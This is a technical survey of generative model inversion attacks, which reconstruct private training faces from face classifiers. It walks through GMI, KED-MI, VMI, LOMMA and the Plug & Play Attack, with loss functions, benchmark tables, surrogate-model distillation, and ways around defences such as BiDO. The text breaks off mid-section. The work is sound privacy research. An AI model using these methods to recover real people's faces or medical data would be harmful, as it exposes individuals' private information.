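# Refinements of generative model inversion attacks: identity losses, reinforcement learning, supervised inversion networks and adversarial examples

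## How generative model inversion works and how its success is scored

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained model to reconstruct features of its private training data. Most work on these attacks uses face recognition as its example. A company trains a classifier on photographs of 1,000 people, keeps the photographs private, and publishes the classifier or sells queries to it. The attacker tries to produce a picture of one of those people's faces. The classifier is called the target model, and the photographs it was trained on are the private data.

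*Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) warns that a thief could use a reconstructed face to get into a system that identifies people by their faces. Models that read chest X-rays learn from patients' scans, and the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also lists medical diagnosis among the settings where an attack could expose sensitive information.

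### Early attacks and the trouble with pixels

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion with a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from medical background and genetic markers. The attacker knew a patient's background and stable dose and wanted to infer a genetic marker. The attacker tried every possible value of the marker in the model and kept the one that best fitted the known dose, giving extra weight to values common in the population. This beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage points.

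There are too many possible faces to try them all, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradient descent in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). Their algorithm starts from some image and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen name. They showed the results to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest classifier, a softmax model, workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time on average, and skilled workers close to 95%. The two more complex networks gave worse results, though still far better than chance.

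The pixel search fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran it against three deep face classifiers, and a separate classifier recognised the intended person in about 0% of the resulting images. The images looked like meaningless patterns, although the target models assigned them to the intended person.

Gradient descent on pixels tends not to produce a face because the search space is so large. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and only a tiny fraction of the possible settings look like a face. Training teaches a classifier to tell faces apart but does little to determine its output on other images. Nothing keeps the search among the faces, so it ends at whatever nearby pattern happens to score highly. Such a pattern is an adversarial example, an input altered or optimised so that a classifier labels it differently from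 how a person would.

### Generative model inversion

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by searching only among images that look like faces. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to score real photographs higher than generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that score well. After training, most latent vectors yield a plausible face. The attacker needs no private photographs to train the GAN, only public images of the same general kind, which show different people. For faces, these are available on the web.

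The method, which its inventors call generative model inversion (GMI), has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the GAN on public data. Zhang and colleagues use a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator returns an open-ended score instead of a probability, and they add a term that rewards diversity:

$$L_{div}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert}\right]$$

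Here $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from latent vector $z$, and $F$ is the target model's feature extractor. The term is large when different latent vectors give images with different features under $F$. Without it, the generator might produce faces that look varied to a person but have nearly the same features in the target model, and the second-stage search would have no signal to guide it.

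In the second stage the attacker freezes both networks and looks for the latent vector that minimises a two-part objective. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, write it in a form that also fits GMI's main successors:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; L_{id}(z) + \lambda\, L_{prior}(z)$$

$$L_{id}(z) = -\log p_T(y \mid G(z)), \qquad L_{prior}(z) = -D(G(z))$$

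Here $y$ is the chosen person, $p_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target model assigns to that person on image $x$, $D$ is the discriminator's score, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the attacker sets. The identity loss $L_{id}$ is the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, which later attacks replace with other functions. It is zero when the target model assigns the chosen person a probability of 1, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. The prior loss $L_{prior}$ falls as the discriminator rates the image more realistic. Zhang and colleagues weight the identity loss instead of the prior loss, multiplying it by 100, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 0.01$.

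The attacker draws a random latent vector, generates an image from it, passes the image through the target model and the discriminator, and computes the loss. The attacker then backpropagates the loss to the latent vector and adjusts the vector slightly to reduce it. GMI repeats the update 1,500 times from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

When GMI attacked classifiers trained on 1,000 celebrities, a separate classifier recognised the intended person in 28% of its images for a VGG16 network, 44% for a ResNet-152 and 46% for face.evoLVe, a specialised face recogniser. Zhang and colleagues' control, which generated realistic faces from public data alone, scored 0% on all three. A realistic face is therefore not enough to pass the test, and the information about the person comes from the target model.

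GMI needs surprisingly little public data. Cutting the number of public identities from 1,000 to 100 cost at most seven percentage points. The kind of data mattered more: with public pictures from a different collection, accuracy against the VGG network fell from 78% to 48%, and aligning and cropping the faces brought it back to 67%. (These figures are higher than the 28% above because GMI can also start from a damaged photograph of the victim and fill in the missing part, which is a much easier task.)

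Zhang and colleagues also argue theoretically that good classifiers inevitably leak sensitive information. They define a model's predictive power as how much the log-likelihood of the correct label rises when the model receives the sensitive features as well as the harmless ones. If one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every label, an attacker can infer the distribution of sensitive features at least as accurately from the first model. The theorem assumes that the attacker already has a fair estimate of how those features are distributed in general, which the public data are meant to provide. It describes the best possible attack, and a real search may fall short of it.

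### KED-MI and VMI

*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) introduced KED-MI, which changed both stages of the attack. GMI's generator learns about faces in general, whereas KED-MI's learns which facial features the target model relies on. The attacker runs each public photograph through the target model and records the probabilities it returns. The discriminator is trained to predict these probabilities as well as detect fakes, and an extra loss term pushes the generator towards images that get confident predictions, as private photographs usually do. In the second stage, KED-MI searches for a Gaussian distribution of latent vectors for each person, with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, rather than a single vector. It draws random noise $\epsilon$, sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ so that typical draws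 score well. Each later draw gives another picture of the same person, with a different pose or expression.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on the VGG16 face classifier, GMI scored 21% and KED-MI scored 72%. Most of the gain came from two ideas, each of which also helps by itself. Training the discriminator on the target's probabilities raised GMI to 35%, and searching for a distribution raised it to 47%. An experiment with handwritten digits shows the generator's role. The target model had classes only for the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contained only 5 to 9. When the goal was a 0, GMI tended to produce a 6, which the target classified as a 0 because it had no class for 6, whereas KED-MI was able to produce a 0.

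VMI, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from probability theory. Its goal is the distribution of images that belong to the chosen person, and it approximates that distribution by variational inference: pick a family of manageable distributions and find the member closest to the one you want. In the generator's latent space this gives

$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[-\log p_T(y \mid G(z))\right] + \gamma\, D_{KL}(q(z) \,\Vert\, p(z))$$

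where $q$ is the distribution under search, $p$ is the standard Gaussian from which the GAN normally draws its latent vectors, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ strays from $p$. The expectation is the familiar identity loss and the divergence takes the place of the prior loss. At $\gamma = 0$ the search settles on the single vector that the target model likes best. As $\gamma$ grows the pictures become more varied and less accurate, until at the limit they are just random faces. Wang and colleagues use this to criticise KED-MI, whose objective contains nothing that stops its Gaussian from shrinking to a point.

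VMI also uses a better generator, StyleGAN, which accepts a separate input at each layer. The early layers mostly control facial features and the late ones lighting and shading, so the attack can change identity without changing the rest. For each layer, VMI learns a distribution with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. On celebrity faces, the full method reached 58% accuracy at $\gamma = 0$ and 39% at $\gamma = 0.1$. With DCGAN, an older and simpler generator, the best result was 37%. Much of VMI's advantage therefore comes from the generator rather than the variational objective.

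### What the attacker can observe

GMI, KED-MI and VMI all need the target model's gradients, which an attacker does not always have. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of access.

- White-box: the attacker holds the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as with a classifier that anyone can download.
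- Black-box: the attacker can submit images and receives only the confidence vector, the list of class probabilities for each image.
- Label-only: the attacker receives nothing but the name of the predicted class.

Terminology varies a little. Zhou and colleagues, for example, treat label-only access as a kind of black-box access.

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can search the latent space by trial and error, or can train a surrogate model to imitate the target's outputs, usually by knowledge distillation. The attacker submits public photographs to the target, records the confidence vectors it returns, and trains a new network on these pairs. If the target scores a stranger's picture as 60% one private person and 20% another, the attacker learns something about which features the target associates with each. The attacker can then compute the surrogate's gradients freely.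 *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes this sequence, in which copying a model makes inversion possible, as a security problem in its own right.

A surrogate is trained to match the target model on public images, so it may match it less well on the private faces, which matter most. Surrogates are also called shadow, student or augmented models. White-box attackers use them too. Nguyen and colleagues distil three from the target model and run them beside it during the search to keep the images from overfitting to a single network.

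Attacks also differ in what they recover. GMI and its successors produce a class representative, a picture typical of one person. Other attacks aim at instance reconstruction, the recovery of the particular input that produced a given output. The attacker trains an inversion network on pairs of confidence vectors and images, and the network then maps any new vector to an image in a single pass. This is quick, but the attacker must first obtain the confidence vector of the victim's own photograph, and Han and colleagues object that attackers can seldom get it. The photograph may also be one that a user submitted after training, in which case the attack exposes a user's input and not the training data.

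### The usual test

Researchers test these attacks mostly on four public face datasets. The splits below come from Han and colleagues; the CelebA split follows earlier work.

| Collection | Contents | Private part | Public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | 30,027 images of 1,000 people | 30,000 images of other people |
| FaceScrub | 106,863 images of 530 people | 200 people | the other 330 |
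| PubFig83 | 13,600 images of 83 people | 50 people | the other 33 |
| FFHQ | 70,000 varied, high-quality images | none | 30,000 images |

The private and public parts of a dataset have no people in common, so the generator cannot have memorised the victim. But both parts come from the same source, with the same cropping and the same sort of celebrity, which makes the attack easier. To correct for this, researchers also train the generator on FFHQ, whose pictures come from the photo site Flickr. When Nguyen and colleagues trained KED-MI's generator on FFHQ instead of CelebA, the attack's accuracy against the ResNet-152 classifier dropped from 80.5% to 52.9%. A real attacker is more likely to have public images from a different source, as in the FFHQ test.

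Nearly every paper uses the same three scores. One is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier, trained on the same private data, assigns to the intended person. Zhang and colleagues insisted on a separate classifier because the target model assigns the pixel patterns described earlier to the intended person, though they mean nothing to anyone else. They trained their evaluation classifier on a large celebrity data set and then on the private identities, of which it recognises 96%. It substitutes for a human judge, but both classifiers may assign an image to a person it does not show.

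The other two scores measure the distance between reconstructed and real images using activations from the evaluation classifier's second-to-last layer, where faces of the same person should lie close together. K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance is the distance from the reconstruction to the closest real photograph of the person in the private data, and feature distance is the distance to the average of that person's photographs. Lower is better for both. The distances have no natural unit, and their scale depends on the evaluation classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report a KNN distance of 1,247 for KED-MI with one classifier and 1.144 for VMI with another.

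Attacks with similar KNN distances can also have very different accuracies. On PubFig83, Han and colleagues measured a distance of 2,110 for an older inversion network with 0% accuracy, and 2,113 for their own attack, with 42% accuracy. Accuracy is also noisier on small test sets. PubFig83 has only 50 private people, so one more success or failure changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

The same attack gets different scores in different papers, even on the same data and the same type of network. The table gives attack accuracy, in per cent, for CelebA classifiers with CelebA as public data.

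| Measured by | Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GMI | 28 | 44 | 46 |
| Chen and colleagues | GMI | 21 | 32 | 31 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GMI | 19.1 | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Han and colleagues | GMI | 18.5 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | KED-MI | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | KED-MI | 74.0 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| Han and colleagues | KED-MI | 70.3 | 76.5 | 74.1 |

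Later papers report lower scores for GMI than the paper that introduced it. Part of the drop probably comes from the scoring, since Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five attempts, judged by identity loss, while Chen and colleagues averaged over all five. Wang and colleagues got only 7% from GMI on CelebA with a different split and a different ResNet. They reimplemented GMI because the original code was not public, and they suggest that the data split, target classifier and tuning may explain the low result.

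A gain is therefore meaningful only against a baseline measured in the same paper, with the same classifiers and generator. KED-MI's three scores on ResNet-152 range from 76.5% to 81%, although the method did not change. That spread is about as large as the 4.2-point improvement Nguyen and colleagues got by adding their distilled models to KED-MI on the same classifier.

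## Logit maximization and model augmentation

That 4.2-point improvement came from one half of a two-part method that Nguyen and colleagues call LOMMA, short for logit maximization and model augmentation. GMI, KED-MI and VMI differ in their generators, searches and prior losses, but all three use cross-entropy as the identity loss. LOMMA changes only the identity loss, so an attacker can add it to any of them.

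### What cross-entropy ignores

The last layer of a classifier receives a vector of numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the image. These numbers are the penultimate activations, $\mathbf{p}$. The last layer holds a vector of weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ for each class $j$, and the logit of that class is the inner product $\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_j$. For a chosen person $k$, the cross-entropy loss is

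$$L_{id} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_j)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_k)$ gives

$$L_{id} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_k)\Big)$$

The logits now appear only as differences. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the loss unchanged.

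In a three-class classifier whose first class is the target, one image might produce the logits (10, 1, 0) and another (2, −7, −8). In both cases the target leads the other classes by 9 and 10, so the loss is about 0.00017 and the classifier's confidence is 99.98%. But the second image, with a target logit of 2 instead of 10, matches the target class far less well. It gets the same confidence only because it matches the other classes even worse.

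A search can lower the cross-entropy by making a face less like the other 999 people without making it more like the victim. This is no problem for a classifier, which only has to tell people apart. Nguyen and colleagues argue that inversion also requires the reconstruction to produce activations close to those of the victim's private photographs, and they use $\mathbf{w}_k$ as a stand-in for those activations.

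As direct evidence, they ran KED-MI against the ResNet-152 classifier for 2,400 steps, picked three people at random, and plotted activations for the private photographs and the reconstructions. The reconstructions of two of the three people stayed apart from the photographs with cross-entropy, but all three moved close with the new loss. Three people is a small sample, but the average KNN distance over the whole test also fell, from 1,247 to 1,169.

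The worked example probably exaggerates how often all the logits shift together. Gradient descent on cross-entropy changes the class weights by amounts that sum to zero across classes, so the sum of the logits should vary little from image to image. A related weakness, the shrinking gradient, is likely to matter more in practice. Once the target probability is close to 1, raising the target logit barely lowers the loss (by less than 0.0002 when it goes from 10 to 15 in the example), so the gradient is tiny and the search stalls. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, observed that the target logit levels off in the later steps of a cross-entropy attack.

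### The logit loss

Nguyen and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the negative of the target logit, plus a penalty:

$$L_{logit} = -\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{w}_k + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_{reg} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_{reg}$ is a reference vector of typical activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term now falls by 1 for every unit increase in the target logit, however confident the classifier already is.

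A search can raise a logit without improving the match. Doubling every number in $\mathbf{p}$, for example, doubles the logit but leaves the pattern of features the same. Without the penalty, the easiest way to lower the loss would be to make the activations as large as possible. The penalty keeps them in the range that real faces produce.

The attacker has no private photographs from which to compute that range, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from public ones. They pass 5,000 public images through the target model, compute the mean and variance of the activations, and draw $\mathbf{p}_{reg}$ from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. Using the mean as a fixed reference worked about as well against ResNet-152 (92.3% attack accuracy, compared with 92.5%) but worse against VGG16 (85.6%, compared with 89.1%).

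The penalty matters less than the argument for it implies. KED-MI scored 80.5% against ResNet-152 with cross-entropy, 90.3% with the logit loss and no penalty, and 92.5% with the penalty at $\alpha = 1$. The penalty's gain of 2.2 points is not much more than the reported spread of about 1.5 points either way. One likely reason is that the generator and the prior loss already confine the search to plausible faces, which cannot produce arbitrarily large activations.

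Too strong a penalty lowers accuracy, which fell to 85.8% at $\alpha = 10$. This setting also gave the lowest KNN distance, 1,111. Perhaps a strong penalty pulls every reconstruction towards the average public face, which shortens the distances but removes some of the person's distinguishing features.

### Overfitting to the target model

The other half of LOMMA addresses a different problem, overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it adapts to accidental features of its training data and performs poorly on new data. In model inversion, the model is fixed and the image adapts to it. Nguyen and colleagues say that a reconstruction overfits when it adapts to random variation in the target model's parameters and fails to pick up the person's features. Such an image has a low identity loss on the target model but a high one on other models that recognise the same people.

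To find out how common this is, they passed 1,500 KED-MI reconstructions made against ResNet-152 to a VGG16 classifier trained on the same private data. For 26.7% of the reconstructions, the identity loss was low on ResNet-152 but high on VGG16. Many of the overfitted images they show look like faces, but not like the intended person.

Some of the 26.7% may be VGG16's own mistakes. *Model Inversion Robustness* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports that an undefended VGG16 face classifier recognises only 89% of real test photographs, so it would presumably reject some good reconstructions too.

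### Model augmentation

An attacker cannot run the VGG16 check, because training a second classifier on the private identities requires the private photographs. But the attacker can distil surrogate models from the target. Nguyen and colleagues use EfficientNet-B0, B1 and B2, whose architectures differ from the target's.

At each step of the search, the attacker passes the generated image through the target model and all the surrogates, computes the identity loss on each, and averages the results:

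$$L_{aug}(x; y) = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big[L_{id}(x; y, M_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{id}(x; y, M_i)\Big]$$

where $M_t$ is the target model and $M_1, \dots, M_N$ are the surrogates. An image that exploits an accident of the target's parameters will usually score badly on networks with other architectures, so the average steers the search away from it. The name comes from data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images to stop a model from overfitting.

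The two changes combine easily. Each network contributes its own target logit, and a single penalty on the target model's activations is enough for all of them.

The surrogates are limited because they are not trained on the victim's data. They can filter out quirks of the target's parameters, but they will reproduce any consistent error in its outputs.

The choice of surrogates matters somewhat. With KED-MI against ResNet-152, one EfficientNet raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2%, two raised it to 84.5%, three to 84.7% and four to 85.9%. Three DenseNets did better, at 89.1%, and a mixture of an EfficientNet, a DenseNet and a MobileNet reached 86.5%. The reported spreads are two to four points, so the smaller differences mean little.

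### Which change helps which attack

The table gives attack accuracy in per cent on classifiers trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, all measured by Nguyen and colleagues.

| Attack | Target model | Public data | Original | Logit loss | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 80.5 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 92.9 |
| KED-MI | face.evoLve | CelebA | 81.4 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 93.2 |
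| KED-MI | VGG16 | CelebA | 74.0 | 89.1 | 82.0 | 90.3 |
| GMI | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 30.6 | 78.5 | 61.2 | 82.4 |
| GMI | face.evoLve | CelebA | 27.1 | 61.7 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| GMI | VGG16 | CelebA | 19.1 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 77.6 |
| VMI | ResNet-34 | CelebA | 60.0 | 68.3 | 64.2 | 74.9 |
| KED-MI | ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 52.9 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| KED-MI | face.evoLve | FFHQ | 51.9 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
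| KED-MI | VGG16 | FFHQ | 41.3 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| GMI | ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 17.2 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| GMI | face.evoLve | FFHQ | 14.3 | 47.9 | 46.1 | 64.3 |
| GMI | VGG16 | FFHQ | 10.9 | 44.4 | 34.9 | 58.7 |

The baselines are fair. Nguyen and colleagues even strengthened KED-MI before the comparison by clipping the entries of its latent vectors to between −1 and 1. This added two points against ResNet-152 and six against VGG16.

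The logit loss helps more than augmentation in every row but one. For KED-MI with CelebA as public data, it accounts for nearly all of the gain, and augmentation adds about one point or less. There was little room left for improvement, since the evaluation classifier recognises only 96% of real private photographs. Even with cross-entropy, the evaluation classifier ranked the intended person in its top five for 98% of the images KED-MI reconstructed from ResNet-152, so LOMMA mostly moved that person from the top five to first place.

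GMI gains much more than KED-MI, and with both changes it slightly outscores the original KED-MI against all three classifiers. Augmentation alone adds 31 to 47 points to GMI's score on CelebA, but only 4 to 8 to KED-MI's. This is probably because GMI searches with a single latent vector, which can settle on a quirk of the target model. KED-MI draws vectors at random around a point, so a quirk that depends on one exact vector would not help it. KED-MI also starts with an advantage because its generator has learned from the target's outputs.

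GMI against face.evoLve is the exception, with 74.1% for augmentation and 61.7% for the logit loss. The gap is well outside the reported spread of four to five points and has no obvious cause. It disappears when the public data come from FFHQ.

Augmentation generally helps more when the public data come from FFHQ. Against ResNet-152, it adds 9.5 points to KED-MI with the logit loss, compared with 0.5 points when they come from CelebA. A generator trained on a different collection produces fewer faces that resemble the victim, so a larger share of the images that score well on the target model may do so by accident. FFHQ is also the more realistic test, so augmentation is more valuable than the CelebA results suggest.

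Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reran Chen and colleagues' digit test on a network that recognizes only the digits 0 to 4. KED-MI's attack accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.2% with the logit loss, 75.2% with augmentation and 100% with both. GMI gained 7 points from the logit loss and 58 from augmentation. Such a network can classify other digits as one of these five, the kind of failure augmentation is meant to catch.

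The logit loss can make the images less realistic. Nguyen and colleagues also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of real photographs and is lower for more realistic images. For KED-MI against ResNet-152, the FID rose from 28 to 39 with the logit loss and stayed at 28 with augmentation. For VMI, it rose from 17 to 25 with the logit loss. GMI's images started out less realistic, with an FID of 57, and improved with either change.

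### Attacks on defended classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues also tested LOMMA against bilateral dependency optimization (BiDO), a defence applied while training the classifier. BiDO weakens the statistical dependence of the network's internal features on the input image and strengthens their dependence on the correct label. It cut KED-MI's accuracy against VGG16 from 74.0% to 42.8%. Adding the logit loss to KED-MI raised it to 64.3%, adding augmentation raised it to 49.3%, and adding both raised it to 70.5%. BiDO cut GMI's accuracy from 19.1% to 5.2%, but LOMMA raised it to 62.1%, well above its accuracy without the defence.

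BiDO still gives some protection, since KED-MI with LOMMA scores 90.3% on the undefended VGG16. But the defence lowers the classifier's accuracy. Ho and colleagues measured both effects for BiDO and two other defences. Mutual information regularisation (MID) limits how much the classifier's output reveals about its input. Their own defence, TL-DMI, trains the early layers on public data and freezes them, so only the later layers learn from the private photographs. All figures are percentages for VGG16.

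| Defence | Classifier's test accuracy | KED-MI | LOMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 87.7 | 93.7 |
| MID | 78.1 | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| BiDO | 80.4 | 39.8 | 66.2 |
| TL-DMI | 83.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 |

LOMMA's advantage over KED-MI is 6 points with no defence and 26 points with BiDO, so a defender who had tested BiDO only against KED-MI would have badly overestimated its protection. The gain on the undefended network is much smaller than the 16 points Nguyen and colleagues found because KED-MI scores 87.7% here, compared with 74.0% in their tests.

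*Rank Matters* (2024) uses overfitting to explain why such defences work. MID, BiDO and transfer learning reduce the information in the classifier's output, which leaves the attacker less with which to overcome overfitting. Against BiDO, however, augmentation gave KED-MI only 6.5 points, compared with 21.5 from the logit loss. If overfitting were the full explanation, augmentation should have worked best. It may have fallen short partly because the surrogates learn from the defended model's outputs and inherit the same lack of information.

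Newer defences do better against LOMMA. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, trained classifiers on photographs with random patches blanked out. This lowered the accuracy of GMI with LOMMA against ResNet-152 by about 40 points and the classifier's own accuracy by 6.25 points.

### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MIBench*, reimplemented 12 attacks in a single toolbox and ran them under shared conditions, which gives an independent check on LOMMA. The table again shows attack accuracy in per cent. The public data are FFHQ for faces, unless stated otherwise, and AFHQ, a collection of animal pictures, for dogs.

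| Private data and target model | Image size | GMI | GMI + LOMMA | KED-MI | KED-MI + LOMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 64 | 15.3 | 55.7 | 40.4 | 71.1 |
| FaceScrub, VGG16 | 64 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 23.3 |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 224 | 7.3 | 73.5 | 25.2 | 62.7 |
| FaceScrub, ResNeSt-101 | 224 | 6.9 | 57.7 | 15.3 | 37.3 |
| FaceScrub, MaxViT | 224 | 1.8 | 37.4 | 11.2 | 29.4 |
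| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 224 | 5.0 | 66.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 (public data: paintings and other art) | 224 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet-152 | 224 | 6.8 | 30.2 | 60.6 | 83.8 |

LOMMA helps both attacks in every row, which is good evidence that the improvement is real, but its size varies greatly. KED-MI with LOMMA reaches only 23% against the FaceScrub VGG16, and almost no attack succeeds when the public data are works of art. On large face images, GMI does better than KED-MI once both have LOMMA, the reverse of their usual order. Some of GMI's gain may come from the optimiser, because Qiu and colleagues use momentum SGD in their version of GMI and Adam in their version of LOMMA.

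They also tested the two changes on a stronger attack, the Plug & Play Attack (PPA), which searches the latent space of a ready-made StyleGAN2 generator. Against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, PPA scored 76.9% with cross-entropy and 88.6% with the logit loss. Adding three surrogates brought the scores to 94.6% and 94.5%, which removed the logit loss's advantage. Averaging over several networks may keep cross-entropy from flattening out, because an image that one network classifies with near-certainty can still have a substantial loss on another.

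The learning rate complicates any comparison between losses. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, replaced PPA's loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or a negatively smoothed version of it, and raised the initial learning rate tenfold. Across 13 ways of training the target, the best attack accuracy for each classifier on FaceScrub rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Against an undefended ResNet-152, it rose from 82% to 97%. Nguyen and colleagues ran GMI and KED-MI at a learning rate of 0.02. The logit loss has a much larger gradient than cross-entropy late in the search, so part of its advantage at a fixed rate may come from bigger steps. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each loss.

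The logit loss has also proved useful beyond classifiers. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images in text. They trained the model on FaceScrub photographs paired with the question "Who is the person in the image?" and the person's name as the answer. A name consists of several tokens, or pieces of words, each with its own logit. The attack adds up the token losses, giving more weight to tokens for which the model attends more strongly to the image. Accuracy was 37.6% with the logit loss, 35.8% with a max-margin loss, which also works directly on logits, and 18.7% with cross-entropy. The logit loss helped less when the attack updated the image after each token separately, scoring 21.8% against 17.7% for cross-entropy.

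### What LOMMA costs the attacker

The original LOMMA needs white-box access because the search uses the target model's gradients and the penalty uses its penultimate activations. Confidence vectors would not be enough even to compute the loss, because they determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. For example, the logits (10, 1, 0) and (2, −7, −8) produce the same confidence vector. A black-box attacker can still use logits from a surrogate model, but their absolute level depends on how the surrogate was trained as well as on the target model.

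The extra computing time is modest. Nguyen and colleagues timed the reconstruction of 300 people with KED-MI on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. It took 0.35 hours with either cross-entropy or the logit loss, and 0.60 hours with augmentation. With both changes, GMI's time rose from 1.61 to 2.85 hours. VMI took 365 hours for 100 people on a different card, and LOMMA increased that by only 4%. Qiu and colleagues found a similar increase for GMI and KED-MI, from under 80 seconds per person to about 130. The attacker also has to distill the surrogates, but only once for each target model.

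The amount of public data also matters. With a tenth of the public CelebA images, KED-MI scored 58.3% against face.evoLve, and LOMMA raised this to 74.4%. With the full set, the scores were 81.4% and 93.2%. Augmentation alone added 3.5 points with the smaller set and about the same with the full one, while the logit loss added 9 points with the smaller set and 11 with the full one.

Tuning may be the hardest part for a real attacker. Nguyen and colleagues could compare penalty strengths and sets of surrogates because they had an evaluation classifier trained on the private photographs. An attacker has no such classifier, and the target model's own confidence is a poor substitute, since overfitted images score well on it. The attacker could tune the attack on a classifier trained on other people and hope that the best settings carry over. The logit loss is fairly insensitive to penalty strength,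 as KED-MI against ResNet-152 scored between 89.5% and 92.5% for every strength from 0 to 2. The choice of surrogates is riskier, because the gap between the EfficientNets and the DenseNets was about as large as the gain from using EfficientNets at all.

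## Poincaré, max-margin and negatively smoothed losses

The logit loss is one of several replacements for cross-entropy, and the others start from the same complaint about its gradient. Write $o_k$ for the logit of the chosen person and $p_k$ for the probability that the target model assigns to that person. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this logit is

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial o_k} = p_k - 1$$

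With logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class as the target, $p_k$ is 0.665 and the slope for the target logit is −0.335. With logits (10, 1, 0), that slope is about −0.00017, roughly 2,000 times smaller. The slopes for the other logits equal their probabilities, which also sum to about 0.00017, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes and the latent vector almost stops moving.

This makes the result depend a lot on the random starting point. The face changes most in the first steps, while the probability is still low. If the search starts from a face with the wrong features and the classifier soon becomes confident anyway, the wrong features stay.

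### The Plug & Play Attack

In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) proposed a loss from hyperbolic geometry as part of PPA, an attack that searches a ready-made StyleGAN2 generator. PPA can reuse one generator against any face classifier, whereas KED-MI needs a new generator for each target model and VMI fits a new distribution for each person. PPA also drops the prior loss, which relies on a discriminator, because the discriminator would pull the images towards the generator's training photographs and away from the private ones.

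StyleGAN2 first turns the latent vector into an intermediate vector $w$ and then turns $w$ into an image. PPA adjusts $w$, in three stages:

1. The attacker draws 2,000 random latent vectors, generates an image from each, and records the target model's score for the chosen person on the image and its mirror image. The 200 best become starting points.
2. The attacker optimises each $w$ to lower the loss. At every step the attack crops the image at random before the target model sees it.
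3. The attacker crops each finished image at random 100 times, more severely than before, averages the scores, and keeps the 50 images with the highest averages.

The random crops guard against images that exploit a quirk of the target model. Struppek and colleagues show three such images that scored close to 1.0 on the target model, though none resembled the intended person. Their average scores fell to nearly 0 under random transformations. An attacker can run this check without any private photographs.

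The loss in the second stage is the Poincaré distance between two vectors:

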